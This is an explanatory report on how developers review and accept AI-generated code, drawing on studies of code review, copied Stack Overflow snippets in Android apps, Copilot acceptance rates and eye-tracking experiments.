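# How developers review and accept AI-generated code they do not fully understand

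## What does it mean to review and accept code written by an AI?

Code review is the inspection of a proposed change to a program before the change joins the team's shared code. For decades, one person wrote the change and another inspected it. Developers now often review code written by code assistants, meaning all AI tools that propose or write program code, and may approve it after reading only part of it or none. Even when people wrote every line, reviewers approved some changes they had only partly read.

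### One change, from prompt to running software

Suppose a developer at a small online shop types a request, or prompt, asking a code assistant to add a "Forgot password?" link that lets customers choose a new password by email. The assistant returns two functions, which are blocks of instructions that the rest of the program can call by name. The first looks up the customer's email address, generates a token (a long string of characters that outsiders should not be able to guess), stores it in the database, and emails the customer a link containing the token. The second runs when somebody follows the link. It compares the token in the link with the stored one and saves the new password.

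The developer's editor displays the proposal as a diff, which marks the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. She can read the diff, and she can start the shop's software on her own computer, request a password reset and check whether the email arrives. She can also run a test, a small program that calls the code and compares the result with the one she expects. A test for this change might request a reset, follow the link, set a new password and log in with it.

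When she is satisfied with the change, she commits it, which records it in the project's history. She usually commits to a branch, a parallel copy where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. Next she opens a pull request on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Colleagues comment on the diff line by line, while automated checks run the tests and scan for known kinds of flaws. After the required approvals, someone merges the change into the shared code base. The team then installs the new version on the shop's servers, where customers can use it.

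Password reset seems easy to build but is a common source of security flaws, according to OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a checklist from a non-profit web security group. The reset token must come from a cryptographically secure random-number generator, work only once and expire. The site must send the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not the account exists, because otherwise a stranger can try out addresses and learn who is a customer. The code must also not rely on the request's "Host header" when it builds the link, because whoever sends the request can fill in that field. An attacker could ask for a reset in a customer's name and have the shop email that customer a link to the attacker's own site. Code can break all of these rules and still pass the developer's test, since the email arrives, the link works and the new password opens the account.

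### Completion, chat and agents

AI code reaches a developer in three ways, and the amount she accepts at one time differs greatly between them.

A completion tool suggests the next lines of code while a developer types. *Taking Flight with Copilot*, by Bird, Ford and colleagues, describes the early version of GitHub Copilot, released as a free preview in June 2021. An editor extension continuously sends requests to a language model, using the file and the region of code the developer is working on. The model returns suggestions within fractions of a second, and each may finish a line or run to several. In the shop, the developer would type the first line of the token function and see a suggestion for the rest. Bird and colleagues watched five professional developers use Copilot for the first time and saw early signs that people with such tools often spend more time reading and reviewing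 code than writing it. One of the five said Copilot could "make you a little lazy when thinking about the logic".

A chat tool answers a written request with code, often a whole function with an explanation. The developer decides where the code goes, copies it into her files, and has to fit it to what is already there.

A coding agent carries out a task of many steps by itself. It reads the shop's files, writes the two functions, adds a place in the database for tokens, writes the email and the web page, runs the tests, and edits its own work until the tests pass. The result is one diff across perhaps half a dozen files. GitHub calls completion and chat "assistive" features, which give advice while a person works. It calls features "agentic" if they can work without direct supervision, though these typically need a person's approval for sensitive actions such as running commands or merging.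 An agent in the editor changes files on the developer's own machine. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works on a branch elsewhere and can also open the pull request. The developer may then see none of the steps between the prompt and the pull request.

Agents have also introduced action approval, in which a developer approves or rejects a step the agent is about to take, rather than the code itself. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the manual page for its agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the agent stops before most file edits, commands and network connections, and an automatic mode in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the person. A developer who allows an agent to run the shop's tests has permitted a command but has not yet judged the reset function.

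The larger units have spread quickly, at least among the customers of one vendor. Truell (2026), in *The third era of AI software development*, reported that Cursor, the code editor whose maker he heads, had about two and a half completion users for every agent user in March 2025, and two agent users for every completion user by February 2026. These figures come from a company that was steering its product towards agents, so they do not give the proportions among programmers at large. Cursor's cloud agents return "logs, video recordings, and live previews rather than diffs", so that people can judge the result quickly and run several agents in parallel. For the shop, this might be a video of somebody resetting a password, which would look the same whether or not the reset token ever expires.

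### Four meanings of "accepted"

Accepting AI-generated code can mean just pressing a key, usually Tab, to keep a suggestion. Bird and colleagues define the acceptance rate as the percentage of displayed completions that users accept. This does not measure how much of the accepted text survives, so they also use a persistence rate, the percentage of accepted completions that remain unchanged after a given interval. In a survey with 2,047 responses from users of the Copilot preview, perceived productivity correlated more strongly with the acceptance rate than with persistence, although the correlation was weak (0.24). Bird and colleagues concluded that people feel more productive when they accept suggestions, even if they must then edit them. An accepted suggestion can thus be a starting point for editing, and the developer can remove it with a keystroke.

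Running the code is a second act. The developer trusts the code enough to execute it on her machine, and she learns how it behaves with the inputs she tries. The third act is committing the code, which adds it to the project's history, and others who work on the branch will build on it. The fourth is approving a pull request that someone else opened. The reviewer vouches for a change to code the whole team depends on, and many projects require that approval before the change can be merged. The percentage of suggestions kept and the percentage of pull requests approved therefore measure different acts, and a high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the other.

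When an agent writes the code, it becomes unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found in public GitHub data that the rate of independent review is higher for agents' pull requests than for humans' if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and lower if she counts as the author looking over her own work.

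### Reading, understanding and checking

A person can perform any of those four acts after reading the code, checking it, understanding it, or doing none of these. Reading means going through the lines of the diff. Checking means gathering evidence that the code does what it should, for instance by running it, testing it or scanning it with a tool. Understanding, which researchers call program comprehension, means knowing what the code does and why, well enough to predict its behaviour, correct it or change it.

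Testing, reading, and understanding code can each happen without the others. A developer can run the tests on a function she has never opened. She can also read every line, find each one sensible, and still not realize that an outsider controls the Host header, because nothing in the diff shows it. A colleague who understands the design completely may overlook a mistyped variable that a test would quickly expose. In vibe coding, people prompt an AI and accept its code without reading it, so they mostly just check how the program behaves.

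Stanley Letovsky proposed a theory in 1987 of how programmers understand code, and *Code Review Comprehension* (Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reviewers. In this theory, a programmer builds a mental model with three layers. The specification layer holds the program's goals, the implementation layer holds its actions and data, and the annotation layer links each goal to the code that serves it. For the reset function, one goal is that a thief should not be able to use an old email. The implementation may contain a line that deletes the token after use and another that compares its age with a limit. Someone who knows what both lines do, but not that they serve this goal, might remove the age limit when a customer complains about an expired link.

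The same theory explains why omissions are hard to catch. A diff shows the lines that exist, so if the assistant left out the age limit, a reader who works upwards from the code will find nothing wrong. Only someone who starts with the goal in mind will look for the line and notice that it is missing. Gonçalves and colleagues observed that experienced reviewers compare the change with the solution they expected and sometimes with an ideal one. Five of the ten reviewers in the study stressed that agreeing on an approach with the author beforehand makes review efficient. A developer whose whole prompt was "add a password reset" has a rough goal but may have no expectation about how the code should achieve it.

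### How people reviewed code that other people wrote

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Most teams have since replaced it with the lighter form in the shop example, where reviewers read a diff in a tool whenever they have time. The official standard can still be strict. In its guide for reviewers, Google generally asks them to look at every line they are assigned and to be sure they understand what all the code does. They may skim some things, such as data files and "generated code", but never a function that a human wrote. Google wrote the exemption for generated code before AI assistants could write functions like a colleague's.

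Reviewers had trouble understanding code changes long before AI. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft while they reviewed real changes, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Many interviewees said their main challenge was understanding the change, and no other difficulty emerged as clearly. Understanding also took up most of the reviewing time, which was behind the complaints about lack of time. Reviewers often did not know the reason for the change, which the diff does not contain.

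In Bacchelli and Bird's study, 44 per cent of programmers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. But only 78 of the 570 review comments (14 per cent) concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small slips of logic, and five concerned security. Another 29 per cent of the comments suggested improvements to style and readability. The programmers also rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding, and 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Bacchelli and Bird inferred that reviewers find few deep defects largely because they do not understand the changes well enough. This is consistent with their evidence, but they studied only one company and did not count how often reviewers approved changes they did not understand.

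Gonçalves and colleagues had ten reviewers, chosen for long experience or because others had recommended them as excellent, think aloud while reviewing 25 changes from their own queues. In some reviews they aimed to understand the change completely. In others they covered a single aspect, such as their area of expertise, or stopped after part of the change. Some reviews were shallow, with the reviewer relying on passing tests or on the colleagues involved. Reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. With larger changes, they started with the easy parts or the core, or split the work into pieces. One said a change was "impossible to fit" into his or her head, and another said, "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI", meaning the automated tests that run on every pull request. They approved only five of the 25 changes outright and commented or asked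 for revisions on the rest. Since even these reviewers limited what they tried to understand while a researcher watched, full understanding of every change was probably not the norm elsewhere.

Reviewers could work within those limits partly because someone else understood what they did not. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that what the author and the reviewers understand together can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands everything. A reviewer who was lost could ask the author, and Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author in person in 20 to 40 per cent of cases. When an assistant wrote the reset function, the developer who opened the pull request may know no more than the reviewer about why it handles tokens as it does. The assistant can generate an explanation on request, but someone then has to judge that explanation too.

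Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, some writers hold that AI reviewers, or the agent's own checks, can replace human review, while others fear that developers will stop building the understanding that review used to require. Both positions depend on what was checked, and by whom, when a person approves code they do not fully understand. For the shop's new feature, the checks might consist of the developer resetting her own password once, the agent running tests it had written itself, and a colleague reading the description and seeing that the tests had passed.

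## What did programmers do with copied code before AI assistants?

Programmers accepted code they only partly understood long before AI could write it. Much of it came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programming problems that opened in 2008. Users post problems and others reply, often with a snippet (a few lines of ready-made code). Readers can vote on the replies and comment underneath. The site holds about 60 million questions and answers, according to *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025). A confused reviewer at Microsoft could walk over to the author's desk, but somebody who copied a snippet usually had only the post and its comments to explain it. Josh Heyer, who managed the site's community team, told the news site The Register by email that "there is always a risk when developers use code they do not fully understand" (*Java security plagued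 by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice*, 2017).

### Tracing snippets into Android apps

Evidence of how much of this code ended up in finished products was anecdotal until *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced security-related snippets from the site into Android apps. The team downloaded all posts as of March 2016 and kept those tagged "android", 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers. They counted a snippet as security-related if it used one of a list of libraries (collections of ready-made code) for encryption, secure connections or logins. Posts often omit the line that names the library, so the team used a tool that infers it from the rest of the snippet. That left 3,834 distinct snippets, 1,360 from answers and 2,474 from questions.

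Two people then read every answer snippet and labelled it secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 420 snippets insecure, reserving the label for code with a definite weakness, such as an encryption key written out in the code or a random-number generator that starts from a fixed text. The team used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The classifier represents each snippet by its words and symbols, gives more weight to those that few other snippets contain, and finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. It does not analyse what the code does. Across the whole collection, the team counted 1,161 insecure snippets, or 30 per cent, of which 741 came from questions.

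Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because Google Play distributes apps as compiled low-level instructions rather than the text a programmer wrote. Fischer and colleagues translated snippets and apps into a common form. For each method (Java's word for a function), they then made a graph showing which instructions use the results of which others. Comparing graphs directly would take too long for a million apps, so they reduced each connected piece of a graph to a list of counts by type of instruction. To compare two lists, they took the smaller number at each position and the larger number at each position, then divided the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. The lists 4, 2, 1 and 4, 1, 1 give 6 divided by 7, or 0.86, which is below the 0.91 they required. The app's method also had to contain every fixed value in the snippet and every security function it named.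 An app therefore still matched if its developer had reordered some lines, but not if the developer had replaced the snippet's encryption key.

Of 1,305,820 free apps, 200,672 (15.4 per cent) contained at least one of the snippets. Of those, 196,403 (97.9 per cent) contained an insecure one. That is about 15 per cent of all the apps, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical ones. The 97.9 per cent is so high, even though 70 per cent of the snippets were secure, because a single insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps.

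That snippet turns off certificate checks. When an app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement identifying the site, and a part of the app called the trust manager checks it. The snippet replaces the trust manager's methods with empty ones, so the app accepts any certificate. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can then pose as a bank's server and read what the app sends. The app still works, and any error message about a bad certificate goes away. An earlier research team interviewed developers who had switched off such checks while testing and forgotten to switch them back on.

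### How far errors could move the figure

Fischer and colleagues tested the classifier on labelled snippets it had not been trained on. In the best of five rounds, it found 65 of the 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 188. If it did equally well on the questions, about 70 of the 741 question snippets it flagged were harmless, and it missed nearly 200 insecure ones. It may have done worse, since Fischer and colleagues trained it only on answers, expecting question snippets to add noise. But these errors would hardly change the number of affected apps, because most of that number comes from the empty trust manager, which is plainly insecure.

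The matching is a bigger problem. An empty method has no instructions, values or function names to compare, so for this one snippet the team checked only whether an app contained empty methods with the trust manager's three names. Java prescribes those names, so a developer who wrote her own empty trust manager without using Stack Overflow would also match. Apps also contain the libraries their developers included, so one paste by a library's author could show up in thousands of apps. The 180,388 apps do contain the flaw, but the match is weak evidence that their developers copied it.

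The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4 per cent of those studied. About 152,000 of the 196,403 apps, more than three quarters, were therefore counted only because of the trust manager. A sceptic could put the share of apps with insecure copied code nearer to 3 per cent than to 15. Other errors make the count too low. The team could not search for a third of the question snippets and 15 per cent of the answer snippets because they were too broken to process, and it did not try to analyse deliberately scrambled code.

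It is also unclear whether the code moved from Stack Overflow into apps or the other way. People presumably copy answers more readily than questions, yet 198,347 apps matched a snippet from a question and only 40,786 matched one from an answer. A question often contains code the asker already has in an app. Fischer and colleagues admit that they cannot prove where the code originated. They argue that it came from Stack Overflow because the site was the most popular of its kind and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps, but common code would attract more views anyway. Copying was also not the only way to get encryption wrong. *CryptoExplorer* (2020), a paper on a website that helps programmers use encryption, cites a study in which more than 72 per cent of 2,324 GitHub projects that used Java's encryption functions misused them at least once.

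### An experiment with four sources of help

An experiment can test whether Stack Overflow makes code less secure or careless programmers simply prefer it. Acar, Backes and colleagues invited 54 people with some Android experience, 89 per cent of them students, to a laboratory in the United States or Germany. Each participant could use only the official Android documentation, only Stack Overflow, only two books, or anything they liked. The results first appeared in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking For*, and *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports them again.

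Everyone received the same unfinished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. The first was to secure a connection to a server whose certificate named the wrong site. The second was to store a user's login name and password on the phone. The third was to let other apps by the same developer use part of this one, and the last was to make a button dial customer support. Each task had secure and insecure solutions that worked equally well for the user. The dial button, for example, could open the phone's dialler with the number filled in, or place the call itself, which requires a permission the app does not otherwise need. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task, and they did not mention security in the instructions.

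They scored first whether the code worked and then, only for working code, whether it was secure.

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure among them | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 51% |

Participants with Stack Overflow solved 67 per cent of their tasks, compared with 40 per cent for those with the official documentation. However, the Stack Overflow group's working code was less often secure. Both differences were statistically significant. The security difference looks milder in the raw counts, because the two groups were about the same size and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, and the documentation group produced 3. Without Stack Overflow,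 some of those 17 might have been left unfinished and harmed no users. In a company, however, somebody would eventually have finished them, and the experiment cannot show whether that code would have been secure.

The groups failed in different ways. People with the documentation or the books could often explain correctly what a secure solution had to do, and some sketched one, without getting any code to run. People with Stack Overflow had code that ran, but some of them scrolled through snippets they could not follow. One said, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." People who could choose their sources read more pages of documentation than of Stack Overflow, but they often pasted a Stack Overflow snippet as time ran out, and their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's.

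Results from students in a short test may not apply to professionals who maintain a product. However, the 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers finished more tasks than the other participants (2.8 on average against 2.1), but their working code was secure only slightly more often (69 per cent against 66).

### Why people pasted without checking

Some participants knew they shouldn't use the code they copied. Acar and colleagues heard one say "I know this is a very bad idea" before using the snippet anyway, and another say that one should not do this in a real app. This is reasonable behaviour in a laboratory, but it means the security results somewhat understate what participants knew.

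Participants never mentioned security while thinking aloud on 79 per cent of the tasks, and only four people searched for the words "secure" or "security". Asked afterwards, they claimed to have considered it on 60 per cent of tasks. Developers outside the laboratory probably had a similar attitude. Acar and colleagues also surveyed 295 developers with apps on Google Play, and most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they had treated it like any other programming problem. The team had emailed 50,000 developers, so those who answered may not be typical.

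A programmer can see at once whether a copied snippet works by pasting it in and running the app. When the snippet opens a connection, *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that this test doesn't show whether the connection is secure, and that judging its security takes knowledge of encryption that most developers lack. Similarly, the developer in the shop who resets her own password and sees the email arrive knows that the reset works, but not whether it is secure.

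### Old snippets

A snippet can change after people have copied it. Jallow and Bugiel describe a C/C++ snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. Nobody had corrected it by December 2018, and an edit in July 2020 fixed two of the three. Anyone who had already pasted the code kept all three unless they returned to the page. Developers sometimes leave a link to the post beside the copied code. Without one, a later maintainer has no easy way to learn that a correction exists.

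An earlier study found that 69 per cent of the C and C++ snippets with weaknesses had never been revised. Jallow and Bugiel repeated the analysis with data from 2022 and found 81 per cent. They could not obtain the original software and used a newer scanner, so some of the difference may come from the tools, but both analyses found that most flawed snippets were never revised. Readers raised security concerns in about 4 million comments, 8 per cent of the total. Only about 98,000 of the 3.1 million posts with those comments, or 3 per cent, also received an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of posts with security edits is probably higher, since most edits have no description.

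Some of these findings no longer hold. Jallow and Bugiel reran six security studies of Stack Overflow on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The other two, both by Fischer and colleagues, looked at insecure Java encryption code. Their results may have held up because few readers know enough to find and fix such code.

### Warnings beside the code

In a 2019 study, Fischer and colleagues built a modified version of Stack Overflow to steer programmers away from insecure encryption code while they were choosing what to copy. A neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples detected the insecure code, and the page displayed a warning beside it with a list of posts containing safer code for the same purpose. If the reader copied the insecure snippet anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder. For 6,402 of 6,442 insecure methods (99.4 per cent), the site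 already had a secure method with the same use.

Twenty-seven students then had an hour to complete five encryption tasks using only Stack Overflow. Sixteen saw the modified site and eleven saw the ordinary one. Both groups got their code to work about equally often, but the code written with the modified site was significantly more secure overall. The gain came mostly from two tasks. For creating an encryption key, 85 per cent of solutions in the group with warnings were secure, against 40 per cent in the other group. For the trust manager, the figures were 77 and 33 per cent. Both groups did well on a third task, and the differences on the remaining two were not significant. Each percentage is based on only a handful of people.

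On one task, every insecure solution in the group with warnings came from a snippet that the page had clearly marked as insecure. On another, four participants used code that the system had wrongly recommended. Others combined secure code from two recommended posts but made it insecure by using an array of zeros for a value that should be random. Both groups copied insecure code at the same rate relative to secure code, but the warnings made people discard it before pasting. Fischer and colleagues attribute this mostly to the reminder. Hardly anyone clicked on the recommended alternatives.

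### Copied code beside generated code

None of these studies involved an AI, so they apply to code assistants only by analogy. Trials with assistants have since measured security directly. The older studies can still help us ask which safeguards around copied code worked, and which of them a developer loses when she accepts generated code instead.

Developers who get code from an assistant instead of searching the web lose the votes, comments and competing answers. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) reports that most developers look for code to reuse through Google. They therefore see several pages by different people. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, participants limited to Stack Overflow opened 53 pages on average. An assistant usually gives one confidently worded answer, without comments from other people who might object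 to it.

Votes were a poor guide to security, though, because they mostly reflected whether the code ran. In the 2017 data, insecure answers scored almost as well as secure ones (4.4 against 4.8 on average), and the 2019 paper cites another team that found higher scores for insecure posts. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* reports that Virginia Tech researchers also found insecure advice among the most upvoted answers. Acar and colleagues examined 41 relevant threads that their participants had visited. Ten offered only insecure code, and three of those ten discussed the risk. Snippets with warnings in the comments appeared in more apps than those without, though popular posts probably attract more warnings and more copying.

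The developer therefore mainly loses evidence that the code works, which she can replace by running it, and an occasional warning she had not asked for. An assistant will list the risks of its code if asked, but the developer has to think to ask, and on most tasks Acar and colleagues' participants did not mention security while they worked.

Copied code also rarely fits unchanged. A password-reset snippet from Stack Overflow refers to a database table the shop doesn't have, so the developer must find what needs changing and work out what belongs there. An assistant that has read the shop's files uses the right table from the start. This removes a source of mistakes, like those of the students in 2019 who assembled secure fragments into insecure code, but it also removes a reason to read the code. None of these studies measured how much understanding people gained by adapting snippets. The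 empty trust manager needed almost no adapting, and participants sometimes successfully pasted snippets they could not follow. The loss of understanding may be small for short pieces of code. It is probably larger when an agent fits half a dozen files together, since a person doing that by hand would have had to learn where everything goes.

The last difference is in how flaws spread. A copied flaw is the same everywhere, so Fischer and colleagues could search 1.3 million apps for it with one pattern. Someone could also correct the post or add a warning for later readers. An assistant writes new code for each request. Two shops that ask for a password reset may get different code with different omissions, and there is no public page where the first could warn the second. If a model tends to leave out the same check, the effect resembles that of one bad post with thousands of readers, but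 the code varies too much for a simple search to find the flaw. The company that makes the model can correct this in a later version, and new customers benefit without having to find a comment, but code that developers have already accepted stays unchanged, as did code copied from the 2013 snippet.

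## How often do developers accept AI suggestions, and how closely do they check them first?

Fischer and colleagues had to search 1.3 million compiled apps to find out which snippets developers had pasted. Accepted AI suggestions are far easier to count, because the maker of a completion tool can log every suggestion shown and every keystroke that accepts one. It is harder to find out what developers do before they accept a suggestion. Researchers have recorded programmers' screens, tracked their eyes and asked them how they work, and their answers do not always match the recordings.

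### The acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is a simple fraction:

acceptance rate = (suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown) × 100

If Copilot shows a developer 40 suggestions and she presses Tab to accept 12 of them, her acceptance rate is 30 per cent. The rate stays the same even if she deletes or completely rewrites five of the 12 a minute later.

The formula also counts a single line and a whole function equally. Suppose 36 of the 40 suggestions were single lines and the other four were 16-line functions, for 100 lines in all. If she kept 12 single lines, she accepted 30 per cent of the suggestions but 12 per cent of the lines. Keeping the four functions and eight single lines would give the same 30 per cent of suggestions, but 72 per cent of the lines. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if both publishers counted the same thing.

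The rate also doesn't show whether she read the suggestions. She may have studied all 12 she accepted or pressed Tab by reflex. The 28 she did not keep are ambiguous too. In the August 2022 version of Copilot, a developer could reject a suggestion by pressing escape or by typing something different, so a suggestion she never noticed counted as a rejection.

### Early company figures

In a survey that Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub published in 2022, acceptance rate correlated with perceived productivity more strongly than the persistence of accepted code did. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe acceptance and perceived productivity as reasonably correlated. However, the correlation is 0.24, so differences in acceptance rate account for roughly 6 per cent (0.24 squared) of the differences in how productive people felt.

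The feeling may also be mistaken, and the correlation doesn't show whether people checked the code. Other early studies measured time instead, with mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues cite three. Google reported in 2022 that its internal completion tool shortened "coding iteration time" by 6 per cent. In a GitHub experiment, people with Copilot wrote a small web server in 55.8 per cent less time than people without it. In the third study, the 24 participants clearly preferred Copilot but did not finish significantly faster.

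*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which developers later deleted 18.16 per cent of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 6.62 per cent, about a quarter in total. If these deletions and rewrites were spread evenly across suggestions, an acceptance rate of 30 per cent would mean that only about 23 of every 100 suggestions were kept without heavy changes.

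Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed two years of logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI in their code editor. The logs contained about 152 million recorded actions. The AI users wrote substantially more code than the others and also deleted significantly more. The team also surveyed 62 professional developers, who reported gains in productivity but little change in how often they edited their code. Together, the results suggest that developers may overlook their own deletions, but they can't prove it because the survey and the logs covered different people. JetBrains, which sells code editors and an AI assistant, collaborated on the study.

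### Twenty-one programmers label their own sessions

Copilot's log records when a suggestion appears and when the programmer accepts or rejects it. To learn what programmers do between those events, Mozannar and colleagues listed 12 activities, including thinking about or verifying a suggestion, writing new code, editing the last suggestion, waiting for the next one, writing a prompt, and testing. They tried the list on themselves and three colleagues until nobody needed another category.

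They then recruited 21 people from their own large organisation, including software engineers, researchers and student interns. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each participant received one of eight programming tasks, such as filling gaps in a table of data or adding a function to an existing program, and had up to 20 minutes to complete it. The instructions were pictures, so that people would write their own prompts instead of pasting the text.

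As soon as a participant finished, the researchers loaded the screen recording into a labelling tool that had cut it into segments at the logged moments. The participant watched each segment and picked the activity that described it, and the group produced 3,137 labels in total. Participants knew whether they had stopped typing to read the suggestion or to plan the next function, which an outside observer can't tell, and they labelled within minutes, while they still remembered. But two people could use the same label differently, and a segment could carry only one label even if the participant did two things in it.

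Participants spent 22.4 per cent of the average session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second at 14 per cent. All but one participant spent at least a tenth of their session on verification, though the share varied widely. Copilot-specific activities, which also included waiting for suggestions, editing them, writing prompts and putting off checks until later, took up 51.5 per cent of the average session.

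The average task took about 12 minutes, of which participants spent a little under three verifying suggestions. The average participant saw about 49 suggestions, so each one got between three and four seconds of checking on average. Participants did not spread their attention evenly, however, as the share of suggestions they accepted during each activity shows.

| What the programmer was doing while the suggestion was on screen | Share accepted |
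|---|---|
| Putting off the check until later | 98% |
| Thinking about or verifying the suggestion | 80% |
| Thinking about other code to write | 12% |
| Writing a prompt | 11% |
| Writing new code | 7% |

Participants accepted 34.0 per cent of the 1,024 suggestions overall. When they stopped to consider a suggestion, they usually accepted it. When they were busy with something else, they kept typing and the log recorded a rejection. (In their text, Mozannar and colleagues give 70 per cent for the suggestions participants considered, not 80, but the contrast is large either way.) The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often the tool interrupts programmers at a bad moment, and it doesn't mean that they examined every suggestion and found two thirds of them wanting. A tool's maker could raise the rate by showing fewer suggestions, without improving any of them.

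Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14.3 to 60.7 per cent. Participants with more professional experience accepted fewer suggestions than those with less (30.0 per cent against 37.6), and those who had used Copilot before accepted more than those who had not (37.6 per cent against 29.3). Each group had only about ten people, and Mozannar and colleagues do not claim that either difference is real.

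The researchers chose short tasks, and 19 of the 21 participants worked in Python. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study can't show whether the time spent on verification replaced a longer time spent writing. Verification here means only that participants remembered thinking about a suggestion, which doesn't show whether they would have caught an error such as a password-reset token that never expires.

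### Accepting first, checking later

Participants labelled 61 segments as putting off the check, meaning that they accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it and planned to look at it later. These suggestions were about as long as those they verified first (76 characters on average against 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

Two of the reasons Mozannar and colleagues give for accepting code before checking it have more to do with the tool. Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey text, and the editor coloured the code once it was accepted, making it easier to read. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time. In one session, it proposed a line that called a function named "cost" before that function existed, so the participant could not judge the line until Copilot had suggested the rest.

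When participants accepted a suggestion before checking it, they verified it immediately afterwards in 53.2 per cent of cases. Some may have returned to the remaining suggestions later, after other work. The probability that they edited a suggestion was 0.53 if they had put off checking it, compared with 0.18 if they had verified it first.

Deferral upsets the usual way of measuring how long people check. The obvious measure is the time between the moment a suggestion appears and the moment the programmer accepts it, which misses everything after the keystroke. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add the time that participants spent verifying the code once it was in their file, and in some cases the time they had spent waiting for it to appear. In symbols, the adjustment amounts to:

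adjusted time = waiting before the suggestion + (moment accepted − moment shown) + verification after acceptance

Suppose the shop's developer pauses at the start of the token function and waits 2 seconds for a suggestion. She presses Tab 3 seconds after it appears, to see it in colour, and then reads it for 9 seconds. The simple measure gives 3 seconds, and the adjusted one gives 2 + 3 + 9 = 14 seconds. If she then deletes the code because the token is guessable, the log still shows an acceptance after 3 seconds, just as it would if she had never read the suggestion.

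For deferred suggestions, including later checks raised the average verification time from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds. A few long checks pull up that average, but the median also rose, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Even when people had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again afterwards 19 per cent of the time, which raised the average from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. Waiting made little difference on average. Because deferral inflates the acceptance rate, Mozannar and colleagues recommend also counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after some interval, such as ten minutes. For example, a developer who accepts four of ten suggestions and deletes one after reading it has an acceptance rate of 40 per cent, but only 30 per cent of the suggestions survive.

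### What eye trackers recorded

Developers who label their own recordings report what they remember thinking, whereas an eye tracker records where they looked. It distinguishes fixations, which are pauses on one spot of at least about 200 milliseconds, from saccades, the quick jumps between them. Long fixations generally go with attention and effort. Short saccades suggest close reading, and long ones suggest scanning or skipping. Researchers have used fixations and saccades to find out whether people look at code differently when they know an AI wrote it.

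In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java programs containing code written by Copilot. The researchers had worded their prompts to produce errors, which left 12 bugs for participants to find and fix. In one program, for example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could run it, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code and did not tell the other half where it came from.

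Participants who were told that an AI wrote the code fixed 57.7 per cent of the bugs, compared with 44.6 per cent for those who were not told. The informed participants also spent longer fixating on the screen (254 seconds per task against 207) and rated their own effort higher. They seem to have searched the code more, though the evidence for that is weaker. Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants had not realised that an AI wrote the code. Many participants found it tidy and well commented, so its appearance gave little warning.

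The result is tentative. The difference in bugs fixed is only just statistically significant, and Tang and colleagues compared the groups on many measures, of which one or two would probably differ by chance. Even the participants who knew the code came from an AI left more than two fifths of the bugs unfixed, although their whole task was to find what was wrong with it. Twelve of the 28 participants had only just completed an introductory Java course, so experienced developers would presumably do better.

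Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether professionals review code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which participants believe a machine did work that a person actually did. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests of about 77 lines. Human developers had written all of the code before October 2021, when neither ChatGPT nor the public version of Copilot existed. In two of the files, a comment said that an invented assistant called CodeForgeAI had generated a particular passage, and gave the supposed prompt. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they looked at it came from the label.

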